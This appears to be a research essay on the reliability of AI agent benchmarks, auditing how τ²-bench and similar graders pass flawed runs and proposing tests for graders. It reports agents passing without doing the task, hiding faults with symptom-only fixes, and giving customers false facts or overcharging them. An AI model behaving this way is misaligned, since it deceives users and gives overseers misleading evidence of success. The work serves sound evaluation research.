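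An agent can pass a τ²-bench task without doing what the customer asked. In Task 10 of the retail set that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, the customer wanted to return two orders. The agent, running on Kimi K2.6, transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The database stayed unchanged and the run passed, but human reviewers judged it a failure.

If the reference solution had included a return, the expected database would have changed and the run would have failed. The expected outcome must therefore have been no change, perhaps because the orders didn't qualify or because the answer key was wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say which. (They also label the task about flight costs as retail, so their domain labels aren't entirely reliable, although returning orders does fit the shop.)

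The transfer looks wrong whether or not the orders qualified for return. Under the retail policy, the agent should transfer a customer only if the request is outside the scope of its actions, and it can handle returns. It should have returned the orders if they qualified and refused if they didn't. The database comparison can't detect the error because a transfer, a refusal and silence all leave the same records.

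### Transfers in telecom

In some telecom tasks, such as those with a locked SIM card, a transfer is the right outcome. Barres and colleagues state that telecom grading uses only assertion functions, but according to the *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, the grader also checks these tasks for a call to the transfer tool.

Inspect Evals supports that account. In its version, a telecom run succeeds only if the agent makes the required tool calls and the end state is correct. GPT-5 scored 93.9% there and 95.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, a difference smaller than the standard error of 2.3 points. The similar scores are weak evidence that the two graders agree on transfers, because a difference in a few tasks would hardly affect the totals. Still, given both descriptions, the current code probably checks for the transfer call.

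The check for a transfer call is necessary because the phone is still broken after a correct transfer. An assertion that the phone has service would fail every agent. The assertion format includes an expected truth value, so a task could instead assert that the phone has no service. However, an agent that does nothing would also satisfy this assertion, and only the missing transfer call would make that agent fail.

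The check doesn't show whether the transfer was justified when the agent made it. Suppose the phone has a locked SIM card and is also in airplane mode. According to the *Explorer*, one fault without a repair makes the transfer the entire answer key. An agent that transfers every customer in its first message would then pass without asking about either fault.

This agent would fail every repairable task, so its overall score depends on how many tasks expect a transfer. The *Explorer* counts 32 such tasks, apparently among all 2,285 generated tasks, which would give the agent a score of 1.4%. The share of transfer tasks could be larger in the 114-task sample.

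Checking for the transfer tool call can also cause false fails. If the simulated customer accepts a transfer and ends the conversation before the agent can call the tool, the agent fails because of the customer's mistake.

### Checking the lookup and the reason

For a refusal, the grader can require evidence that the agent looked up the relevant fact and gave the customer the right reason. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the policy requires the agent to check the ticket before refusing. The table shows the verdict if the grader checks only the database, and if it adds one or both of the other requirements:

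| What the agent does | Database only | Database and lookup | Database and reason | All three | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Guesses that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Looks up the ticket, then promises a refund but doesn't issue it | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Looks up the ticket, then transfers the customer without explanation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
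| Looks up the ticket and refuses for the right reason | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The lookup is easy to check because the benchmark records every tool call, but it doesn't prove that the agent used the result. An agent that reads every record and refuses every request would pass this check. A grader that requires one particular call can also fail an agent that found the same fact another way, for instance in a list of the customer's bookings. The grader could avoid this by accepting any tool result that contains the ticket's refund rule.

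Checking the reason the agent gives is harder. A text search for "non-refundable" would pass an agent that says "I'll check whether your ticket is non-refundable" and then stops, but fail one that correctly says "this fare can't be refunded". A language model can handle such differences in wording, but it may also pass replies that should fail. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Zhu and colleagues found that the model grading the answers accepted empty replies on tasks marked "N/A".

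A program should therefore reject runs with empty replies or missing lookups before a model judges the reason. Vaghasiya and colleagues use this order in their benchmark, where the judge can't overrule a failed check of the facts.

### Pairing a refusal with a request to grant

Another remedy is to give the agent two tasks with the same request but different facts. Suppose two customers want to cancel a flight under a policy that permits cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. One booked 21 hours ago and the other 25 hours ago. The agent gets credit only if both end states are correct.

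| Agent | Booked 21 hours ago | Booked 25 hours ago | Average | Passes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Pass | 50% | No |
| Cancels every booking on request | Pass | Fail | 50% | No |
| Applies the 24-hour rule | Pass | Pass | 100% | Yes |

Pairing a cancellation the rules permit with one they forbid tests the agent without judging its words, so it doesn't show whether the second customer got an explanation. An agent could cancel the first booking, correctly leave the second in place and never answer the second customer. Putting both requests into one conversation has the same weakness, because the agent can carry out the permitted request and ignore the other.

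Pairing also fails if the tool enforces the rule. If the cancellation tool returned an error for bookings more than 24 hours old, an agent that tried to cancel every booking would pass both tasks without knowing the policy. The pair has to test a rule that appears only in the policy document.

A score for pairs isn't comparable with an ordinary success rate. An agent that handles each task correctly 90% of the time passes only 81% of the pairs if its errors are independent.

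### Reporting the do-nothing score

Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends that benchmarks include results for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included such a result, which came from a search engine. A do-nothing agent is easy to run because it needs no language model. If its 38% on the airline tasks had been printed beside GPT-4o's 35%, readers would have seen that the airline score was not a plain measure of skill.

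Publishing a silent agent's score doesn't correct any verdicts. Subtracting that score from another agent's result would be a mistake, because an agent that reads the ticket and explains the refusal deserves to pass, even though a silent agent would pass too. It is more informative to report success separately for tasks that a silent agent passes and tasks that it fails.

The trivial agent used as a baseline also has to suit the success criterion. If a grader requires a lookup, an agent that does nothing scores zero on refusal tasks, but one that looks up every record and then says nothing may still pass. Telecom tasks need a baseline agent that transfers every customer immediately, and tasks that require certain text in the replies need one that lists all the data.

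## What a correct end state leaves unproved

Suppose John Smith's mobile data works again. The speed test returns "excellent", his line has gained the 2 GB he agreed to buy, and the agent has changed nothing else. This run passes even a strict check of the end state. But anyone who reads the score is likely to draw three conclusions from it:

- The fault is gone.
- The agent identified the cause.
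- The agent kept the company's rules and told the customer the truth.

A sound check of the end state shows only that the fault is gone. An agent could pass it by having John try every setting on his phone, which would turn off the slow VPN without revealing that it was the cause. An agent could also pass after wrongly telling him the 2 GB were free, because his phone and the records would end up the same either way.

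John may not care how the agent found the repair, but the company has more reason to, because an agent that succeeds by trying every fix on a list may fail on a fault the list doesn't cover. John may also switch the VPN back on next week if nobody told him it was the problem.

### Repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis

Nobody seems to have measured how often customer-service agents repair a fault they have misdiagnosed. The closest evidence comes from cloud computing, where companies use agents to repair failing systems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) plants faults, such as a wrong network port, in live cloud applications. For each of its 90 problems, the agent first submits a written diagnosis of the cause and later submits again to declare the repair finished.

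A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what exactly is wrong, and how far the damage extends. It agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Programs check the repair on the running system, testing that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy again.

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, each with and without distracting disturbances in the system. Repair succeeded in 68% to 89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. A correct diagnosis clearly helps, but agents often made a successful repair without one.

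These figures start from the diagnosis, but to judge what a pass proves, we need the share of successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. We can calculate it from the published rates. In runs without disturbances, Stratus, a specialized repair agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired the fault 78.5% of the time and got both the diagnosis and the repair right 54.8% of the time. So 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis (1 − 54.8/78.5). Across all the conditions tested, this share ranged from 16% to 36%.

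Clark and colleagues give two explanations. Some agents recognized a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that worked, without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. An agent that corrected itself may have known the cause by the end, so the 16% to 36% range probably overstates how often agents fixed something they never understood. Asking agents for a second diagnosis after the repair would distinguish the two groups.

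A weak check of the repair can pass a fix that only hides the fault. In ITBench, an older benchmark of the same kind as SREGym, an agent can pass 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting components in a loop until the alert clears. SREGym avoids this problem by testing the live system instead of the alert.

SREGym's rates come from cloud systems, not customer service, and may not carry over to a simulated phone. The telecom policy lists the likely faults and their remedies, so an agent can work down the list and restore the connection without identifying which fault was the cause. Undiagnosed repairs could therefore be more common in the phone simulation than in the cloud.

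### Patches that pass every automated check

In software repair, a patch can pass several automated checks and still leave the fault in place. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) had agents patch 178 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. To pass, a patch had to stop the original input from crashing the program, keep the program's existing tests passing, and prevent related crashes during 12 hours of testing with automatically varied inputs.

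Kumushi, the researchers' own agent, produced 152 patches that passed all three checks, and OpenAI's Codex produced 153. On this evidence, the two systems are equally good.

Graduate students with experience in security research then read the patches without knowing which system had written them, with three raters per bug. They classed 57 of the 305 patches, or 19%, as symptom fixes, which prevent or reduce the crash but leave the underlying defect in the program. The table sorts these patches by type:

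| Type of symptom fix | Patches | How it hides the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | 20 | Adds protection at the point where the program crashed |
| Downstream guard | 9 | Protects a later step that uses the bad data |
| Value masking | 8 | Covers up a bad value but leaves the code that produces it |
| Corrupt-state tolerance | 8 | Lets the program carry on in a corrupt state |
| Trigger block | 3 | Blocks the particular trigger of the crash |
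| Incomplete coverage | 3 | Protects only some of the affected paths |
| Lifetime masking | 3 | Hides an error in how long the program keeps a piece of memory |
| Wrong location | 2 | Changes code away from the defect |
| Ineffective guard | 1 | Adds a check that doesn't do its job |

Several of these have counterparts on a support desk. When a customer's picture messages fail, telling the customer to stop sending pictures is a trigger block. Adding data to John's line while leaving the VPN on is incomplete coverage.

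The raters also directly compared the two patches for each of the 144 bugs that both systems patched. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and judged the other 37 pairs equal. If the raters had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0065).

When both patches repaired the defect, the raters preferred the more precise one and counted unrelated edits against a patch, so the comparison measures overall patch quality, not just whether a patch hides the defect. Symptom fixes, which hide the defect without repairing it, made up 15% of Kumushi's patches and 22% of Codex's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement between the raters was moderate, and Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own system. The study is good evidence that experts can see differences the automated checks miss, but weaker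 evidence that Kumushi hides fewer defects than Codex.

One of its cases also shows that an agent can find the cause and still hide the fault. An audio library used a block size from the file without checking it. Codex worked out the missing check, but after reading more code it dropped most of that idea and put guards where the crash occurred. A grader that checked only whether the agent had identified the cause might have passed this patch.

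This study doesn't concern customer service either. Someone reviewing a software patch has to discover what the defect was, whereas the designers of a simulated phone planted its faults and so can test for each one directly.

### Passing runs that broke the rules

The evidence on conduct comes from customer service itself. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They then examined the runs that passed. They call a pass a "corrupt success" if it violates any of six requirements:

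- The agent's actions follow the company's policy.
- Its statements about the policy are accurate.
- Its claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- The data it reports match what the tools returned.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

GPT-5 judged each run using the policy, the task's answer key and the full record of the run. It marked each of the six requirements 1 if met or 0 if violated. Cao and colleagues multiplied the original result by all six marks, so a single violation turned a pass into a fail.

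| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate with the six requirements | Passes with a violation | pass^4 | pass^4 with the six requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
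| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. The requirements also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral went from 7 percentage points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind.

In one run, Kimi moved a customer to the right flights but told him the second left at 5 p.m., when the booking system had it leaving at 11 p.m. In another, a customer agreed to pay $69 to upgrade a ticket, and Mistral charged his gift card $209. Both runs left the database exactly as the answer key required, but the database doesn't record what the agent told the customer.

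A third customer, Mei Brown, falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run passed because the correct outcome was an unchanged database, but the colleague might well have compensated her because of the note.

The models tended to go wrong in different ways. In the airline domain, GPT-5's most common violation was breaking the policy, Kimi's was misstating it, and Mistral's was reporting false data, such as wrong totals and invented flights.

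### How far the result depends on the judge

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them, or 95%. The rate was almost the same for each model. They also checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments, covering types of error that a program couldn't verify, and confirmed 89%.

In these checks, the judge rarely raised a false alarm in the airline domain. Finding the violations it missed would require reading passes it hadn't flagged, so the true share of passes with a violation could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it overlooked its own mistakes more often than those of other models, its lead in the table is too large, and reading only the flagged runs can't reveal this bias.

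For unnecessary or forbidden actions, Cao and colleagues used a program to compare the agent's calls with those in the answer key. It found an extra call in about 90% of the cases the judge had flagged. This is weak support for the judge's flags, because an agent that takes a legitimate route missing from the answer key will also make extra calls.

The human reading also contains mistakes. In separate runs of the same task, GPT-5 and Mistral both told the customer that she couldn't add insurance after booking, but Cao and colleagues call this a correct refusal by GPT-5 and a false statement about the policy by Mistral. In the run with the $69 upgrade, they also say that Mistral invented the original fare of $131, because the customer had paid $161. But the new fare was $340 and the charge was $209, a difference of $131, so the other $30 she had paid was probably for something else, such as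 insurance. Neither mistake changes the verdict, because both of Mistral's runs contain worse violations.

Errors in the answer keys may explain some of the violations. One of Mistral's violations was cancelling a reservation for a reason the policy doesn't accept. If the agent did cancel it, the run could match the expected database only if the answer key also included the cancellation. In that case, either the key breaks the policy or the judge misread the policy. A faulty key is quite possible, given the known errors in the original airline tasks.

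The definition of a violation affects the result more than the judge's error rate does. Kimi told one customer that basic-economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that the customer could still upgrade the cabin. That omission disqualifies a run, just as charging $209 instead of $69 does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores severity.

Their counts by type of error also allow a narrower count for the airline domain. Including only passes in which the judge found that the agent's conduct broke the policy lowers the flagged share from 27% to 11% for GPT-5 (13 of roughly 120 passes), from 38% to 15% for Kimi (14 of 96) and from 78% to 29% for Mistral (23 of 80). The narrower count still includes some cases where the agent only offered something the policy forbids. But it is too lenient, because it leaves out the false departure time and the false note about Mei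 Brown. A fair figure for serious violations probably lies between the two counts.

### Passes that happened by accident

Some of the 131 runs passed only because the conversation ended before the agent could act. In one, a simulated customer named Sophia Taylor has a family emergency and wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket that the policy doesn't let her cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance. It then found her a new flight for $186, which the policy permits, and she told it to go ahead. The model playing Sophia put its stop marker in the same message, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the run passed.

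If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have failed the task. A new booking satisfies the task's two plain-language assertions, that the agent should not cancel Sophia's reservation and should not change its flight. However, the task also compares the whole database with an expected state in which nothing has changed. The two checks therefore give opposite results for a legitimate new booking.

(GPT-5's conduct wasn't faultless here, since it had earlier tried to transfer Sophia after she had refused a transfer.)

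Mistral's run on the same task ended in the same way but should have failed. Mistral offered to cancel the ticket and give Sophia a $100 certificate, both against the policy. She accepted, and her message again ended the conversation before the agent could act. In a third run, Liam Khan wanted to move three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted him a new total of $1,197, but that was the fare for one passenger, and the fare for three was $3,591. He accepted, the conversation ended, and the run passed because the booking was unchanged, which matched the answer key.

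Giving the agent one more turn after the customer's final confirmation would expose both of Mistral's runs if Mistral then tried to do what it had promised. The extra turn would also change GPT-5's pass to a false fail unless the benchmark's developers corrected the answer key first.

### Action matching and plain-language assertions

Two of τ²-bench's checks, action matching and natural-language assertions, cover more than the end state. As Barres and colleagues describe it, action matching tests only whether the reference solution's calls are present, so it doesn't penalize extra calls or a different order.

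Action matching adds little to the evaluation of repairs. If a fault has only one remedy, a working phone already shows that someone applied it. If there are several, action matching can fail a sound repair. Matching actions also doesn't prove that the agent diagnosed the fault, because an agent that has the customer change every setting on the phone will make all the required calls. Action matching is more useful for lookups and transfers, which don't change the end state.

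Barres and colleagues give "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" as an example of a natural-language assertion, but an agent could satisfy this wording in several ways without making a diagnosis. It could have the customer reseat the SIM card as one of ten things to try, see the signal return, and say that the card must have been loose. It could also list every possible cause at the start, so one of them is bound to be right.

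A better assertion would name the cause and specify when the agent must identify it. For John, it might read: "Before asking John to disconnect the VPN, the agent told him that the VPN was slowing his connection." SREGym's nine questions follow a similar approach. They cover the component and the specific defect, and a diagnosis loses marks for blaming too much, which penalizes an agent that lists everything. However, the precise wording of John's assertion would also fail an agent that reasonably asked him to disconnect the VPN as a test, saw the speed improve and then explained the cause, even though this is a good way to diagnose the fault.

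### Separate verdicts and joint checks

Two benchmarks from 2026 were designed to include conduct in the score. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 tasks from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, all fields where regulations govern how a company handles a request. It gives each run one verdict for the outcome and another for the process.

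In one example, a customer phones her bank to report an error on her account. If the bank requires written confirmation of the report, a US regulation obliges it to tell her so and give her the address to send it to. Two agents might file identical disputes, but an agent that doesn't give her this information fails the process check.

Across seven models, 69.3% of runs passed the outcome check, but only 13.8% passed both the outcome and process checks. About four out of five runs with a correct outcome therefore failed the process check. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs passed the outcome check and 5.7% passed both.

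Here too, most of the result depends on a language model acting as judge. Of the 466 runs that passed on outcome and failed on process, 329 failed only because of the judge, 38 only because of fixed rules that a program checks, and 99 because of both. An expert also reviewed 120 runs by one model. The published accuracy figures imply that the expert passed 27 of these runs on process and the judge passed 33, so a harsh judge doesn't explain the low pass rate. But the expert rejected 10 of those 33. Yu and colleagues had used these runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower. When they replaced the judge with a newer model on 720 runs, the share that passed both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

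In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a run passes only if it passes every check listed for its task. The checks vary across the 555 business tasks and can cover the agent's tool calls, the details it entered, the order of its steps, its replies, the final state, and things it must not do. The 16 systems tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks.

For four of these systems, grading only the agent's replies would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. This measures the gap between what agents said and did. It doesn't show how many bad runs would have passed a check of the final state alone, which is the more relevant figure for τ-bench.

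On the 165 tasks that forbid something, the systems respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Obeying the prohibitions is therefore weak evidence that an agent did its job, and an agent that did nothing would obey them all.

One of their runs shows why checks on conduct can't replace the check of the end state. An agent completed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and the error appeared only in the final state, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

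The choice between separate and joint verdicts depends mainly on what readers need to know. A joint verdict gives the stricter single score, but a bank would want to know whether a failing agent filed the wrong dispute or filed the right one without the required notice. Banerjee and colleagues use a joint score but keep the result of each check, so readers can still tell these failures apart, which they could not do if only the joint score were published.

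### What required steps cost

Every required step gives a good agent another way to fail. For example, in CXBench's normal mode, the agent prepares a case and the benchmark's software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. In a second mode, the agent submits the case itself, and 1 of GPT-5.4's 120 runs passed both verdicts. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks on how the case was submitted and rescored the same runs, 22 passed.

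A rule in one of their sample tasks, which bans the agent from submitting directly, suggests what went wrong. The rule makes sense if the software is supposed to submit the case, but it would fail almost any agent that uses the submission tool it was given in the second mode. The agent's service to the customer was the same at a score of 1 as at a score of 22.

The problem may also affect CRM-Agent-Bench. For all 16 systems, the most common reason for failure was a mismatch between the agent's actions and the required ones, which occurred in 54 to 157 tasks per system. Some agents surely left out a step that mattered, but others may have found a sound route that the benchmark didn't list. Banerjee and colleagues verified that each task has a reference solution that works, but this doesn't rule out other valid solutions.

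A reasonable test is whether skipping a step would be wrong even if everything turned out well. Asking before charging a customer's card passes this test because the decision belongs to the customer. Giving a notice required by law also passes. Checking airplane mode before the SIM card does not, because the customer loses nothing if the agent checks them in the other order.

Prohibiting an action is often safer than requiring a step because the agent can still choose how to do the task. For the $69 upgrade, a grader could forbid any charge larger than the amount the customer last agreed to. That would catch Mistral's $209 charge without restricting which tools the agent uses or how it words the request.

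Diagnosis is harder to handle this way. An agent that restores John's connection by luck has still restored it, so failing the run would misrepresent the result. But a pass alone would overstate the agent's skill. A separate diagnosis score, as in SREGym, avoids both errors. A benchmark needs one if it claims to measure troubleshooting, but not if it claims only to measure resolved calls.

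## Testing a success criterion before trusting its scores

The program that grades a run can have bugs, and one bug can distort every score. Software engineers look for bugs by running a program on inputs whose correct output they already know. Chen observes that benchmark developers rarely test a grader this way, because they treat it as the definition of success.

### Runs with a known verdict

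Chen tests the grader on runs whose correct verdict is clear in advance:

- A run that accomplishes nothing must fail.
- A run in which the agent states the required facts but makes none of the required changes must fail.
- A run that carries out the reference solution must pass.
- A run that states a required fact in an accepted alternative spelling must pass. For example, a grader that looks for "1628" should presumably accept "1,628" too.

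The first test needs a task that requires the agent to change something, because τ-bench's grader passes an agent that does nothing on many refusal tasks. Chen reports that a repaired copy of the grader passed every test, so the tests presumably used tasks that require a change.

These runs show whether the verdict is right, but not whether grading has side effects. Chen adds five checks on the state of the database:

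- Grading a run must not change the database.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
- The verdict must not depend on which runs the grader handled earlier.
- If the grader hits an error partway through, it must restore the database and report the error.
- Once the conversation has ended, the database must stay as the agent left it, and the record must contain no further actions.

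Both kinds of test are necessary because a grader can give wrong verdicts without changing the database, or corrupt the database and still happen to give the right ones.

### Planting defects in the grader

To measure how much these tests catch, Chen planted defects in the grader. The 21 defective versions included graders that pass every attempt, ignore the database, or fail to restore it after an error. Chen ran each version on the retail tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for a total of 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen couldn't show that the defective grader behaved differently from the correct one. The tests caught 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarm on the repaired grader.

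The same defective version, a grader that hides its own errors, caused all three misses, one in each domain. The error-handling check can only assess visible errors, so it recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. Anyone who uses such tests should therefore investigate an unexpected "not applicable".

Chen wrote both the tests and the defects, so the 54 out of 57 doesn't measure how often the method would detect unknown bugs. The retail and airline tasks also share one grader. The method didn't work when Chen tried it on AppWorld, a separately built benchmark, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct end state and so had no run that was certain to deserve a pass.

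*VerifierBench* (2026) includes a task only if the task's test cases exposed every defect the developers had planted in its grader. Because tasks were selected this way, the perfect result across all 222 tasks and 1,410 combinations of task and defect doesn't show how well an ordinary benchmark's tests would do.

### The unrestored database

One planted defect reproduces a real one that Chen found in τ-bench. The reward function takes a fingerprint of the database the agent left behind. It then resets the database, replays the reference solution, and compares the result with the fingerprint, but it never restores the agent's version.

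The verdict it returns is correct, and τ-bench's own runner uses that verdict without reading the database again, so scores from that runner are unaffected. But Chen's experiments used a separate program that scored each run after the conversation had ended. By then the database contained the result of the reference solution, so the program compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye would have passed the database check.

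Chen recorded 4,320 runs on 30 retail tasks, and 4,194 of them passed the database check. Replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database reduced that number to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent said, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 runs lost their overall pass and none gained one.

Two checks give good reason to trust the replay. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character. The replay also reproduced the original verdict for each of a further 137 runs, which had hit the step limit and so never triggered the defect.

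| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The defect raised some scores more than others, which distorted the comparison between agents. Without it, DeepSeek's agent scored about 34 percentage points lower and Qwen3.7-Plus about 25 points lower, and DeepSeek's agent fell from first place to third. There is no clear winner with or without the defect, because the gap between first and second place is within the margin of error in both cases.

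Chen attributes the error to both programs, because the benchmark left the database in the wrong state and Chen's own program read it again. Grading one finished run twice would have exposed the problem without any language model.

### Near-misses in individual tasks

A bug-free grader can still give wrong verdicts on a task with a poor answer key, so each task needs its own tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Veritas* on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. A program derived several other runs from each reference solution: an empty run, near-misses that left out a step or changed one value slightly (such as a number off by one), and equivalents that added something harmless, such as an extra lookup.

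| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Every verdict was correct | 89 |
| The empty run failed, but at least one near-miss passed | 33 |
| The empty run passed the database comparison | 24 |

In the middle group, the grader caught only 53% of a task's near-misses on average. The 24 tasks in the last group are all airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing, and 23 of them also don't require the agent to state any facts. An agent that does nothing therefore gets full marks on 23 of about 50 airline tasks, roughly 46%, compared with 38% of the original set. The banking tasks were added in the current version of the benchmark, so the airline tasks tested here are probably the corrected ones. If so, the corrections didn't stop an agent that does nothing from passing.

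A run designed to be wrong may still be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also took correct solutions to command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and cut them short or corrupted them, and the official tests accepted 44 of the 133 results. Fifteen of those 44 had the same effect as the correct solution. The researchers reviewed the other 29 by hand and found that 19 still met every requirement of the task. A customer-service run with a missing step could also be acceptable if the step was an unnecessary lookup.

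Every equivalent run passed in the airline and banking tasks, but an extra lookup is a very mild variation. To find out whether a criterion is too strict, the tester needs a valid solution that uses a different method. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports eight such solutions that the state checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, failed to accept.

Zhang and colleagues tested incomplete repairs on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, by removing one section at a time from a correct patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. They didn't test telecom, so this is their closest evidence on incomplete repairs.

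### A defective tool under the grader

A benchmark's tools can be wrong too. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared tools' descriptions with their code. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the tool for buying extra data requires an active line, according to its description. The code includes a check for this, but the check is disabled. In one test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

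One test of the grader used a constructed run for each of the 1,120 generated telecom tasks whose reference solution buys data. Each run suspends the line just before the purchase and reactivates it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 runs. After the tool was repaired, it refused the purchase, and all 1,120 runs failed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the grader rewards the defect and penalizes the repair. They are right that it rewards the defect, because it doesn't distinguish permitted purchases from forbidden ones. Their criticism that it penalizes the repair is slightly overstated, because a customer who never receives the data still has a broken connection, so the run should fail.

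The 1,120 runs are artificial and don't show how often agents take this path. No reference solution buys data for an inactive line, so tests built only from reference solutions would miss the defect.

They found another defect in the airline domain, where the cancellation tool doesn't make the cancelled seats available again. The grader can't detect this by comparing databases because it builds the expected database with the same tool. The code includes a note that the feature is missing, but agents never see this note.

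Reading the code revealed seven of the eight defects confirmed across four benchmarks. The automatic checker also missed most of the defects planted to test it. Reading the code of every tool that changes something is therefore still worth the time, and the telecom agent has only six such tools.

### Comparing verdicts with experts

Scripted runs test for mistakes that somebody anticipated. Experts can find others by reviewing what real agents did and comparing their own verdicts with the grader's. Vaghasiya and colleagues did this for 496 tasks from four benchmarks, with three experts and about 11 minutes of work per task. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%.

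| Benchmark | Main method of grading | Tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and checks on messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and states | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Language models didn't solve the problem. LiveMCPBench had the highest error rate, and its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 repeats of the same test, partly because the agent also behaved differently each time.

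The 11 errors in τ²-bench retail were eight false fails and three false passes, one of which was the unjustified transfer in Task 10. Correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points. These errors came from scoring one agent, Kimi K2.6, and another agent would probably trigger different ones.

In the flight-cost case, one of the false fails, the grader's expected answer was "1628", but the agent correctly gave $708, the total for the remaining reservations ($402 and $306). The final database and all five expected actions were right, so the wrong expected answer alone caused the failure. The audit labels this task as retail although it concerns flights, so the eight false fails and three false passes may not all be retail tasks.

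Vaghasiya and colleagues then built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas (unrelated to *Veritas*). After each turn, small programs check facts such as whether a file exists or a record has changed. A language model judges only what these programs can't, such as whether the agent confirmed the result clearly, and it can't pass a run that failed the programs' checks. If a tool call fails, the agent may correct it, and the benchmark records first-time successes separately from corrected ones.

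The Tool-Veritas researchers tested their benchmark with six models on 70 tasks each. Experts agreed with 401 of the 420 verdicts, or 95.5%, and the other 19 were all false fails. This is encouraging, especially the absence of false passes, but the researchers were assessing their own benchmark. The tasks and most of the models also differ from those in the audit, so the 95.5% isn't directly comparable to the roughly 90% for τ²-bench retail.

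Sonnet 4.6 had no false fails, while GPT-4o-mini had six. According to Tool-Veritas, Sonnet 4.6 solved 66 tasks and GPT-4o-mini solved 58, but the experts counted 66 and 64. The grader agreed with the experts 95.5% of the time, yet it widened the gap between the models from two tasks to eight.

### Wrong answer keys

Running the reference solution won't reveal a mistake in it, because the grader computes the expected end state from that same solution. Someone has to check the solution against the policy and the customer's script.

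Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known issues in 24 of the 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes what led to their removal. Some answer keys contained values of the wrong type or the wrong passenger details. Others included flight cancellations that the policy doesn't allow the agent to make, or certificates for which the required conditions weren't met. Some tasks involved dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible.

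*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives specific examples. The key for Task 16 awards a certificate without the change or cancellation that the policy requires first. The key for Task 25 has a mismatched date of birth, and the one for Task 26 cancels a reservation whose date has passed.

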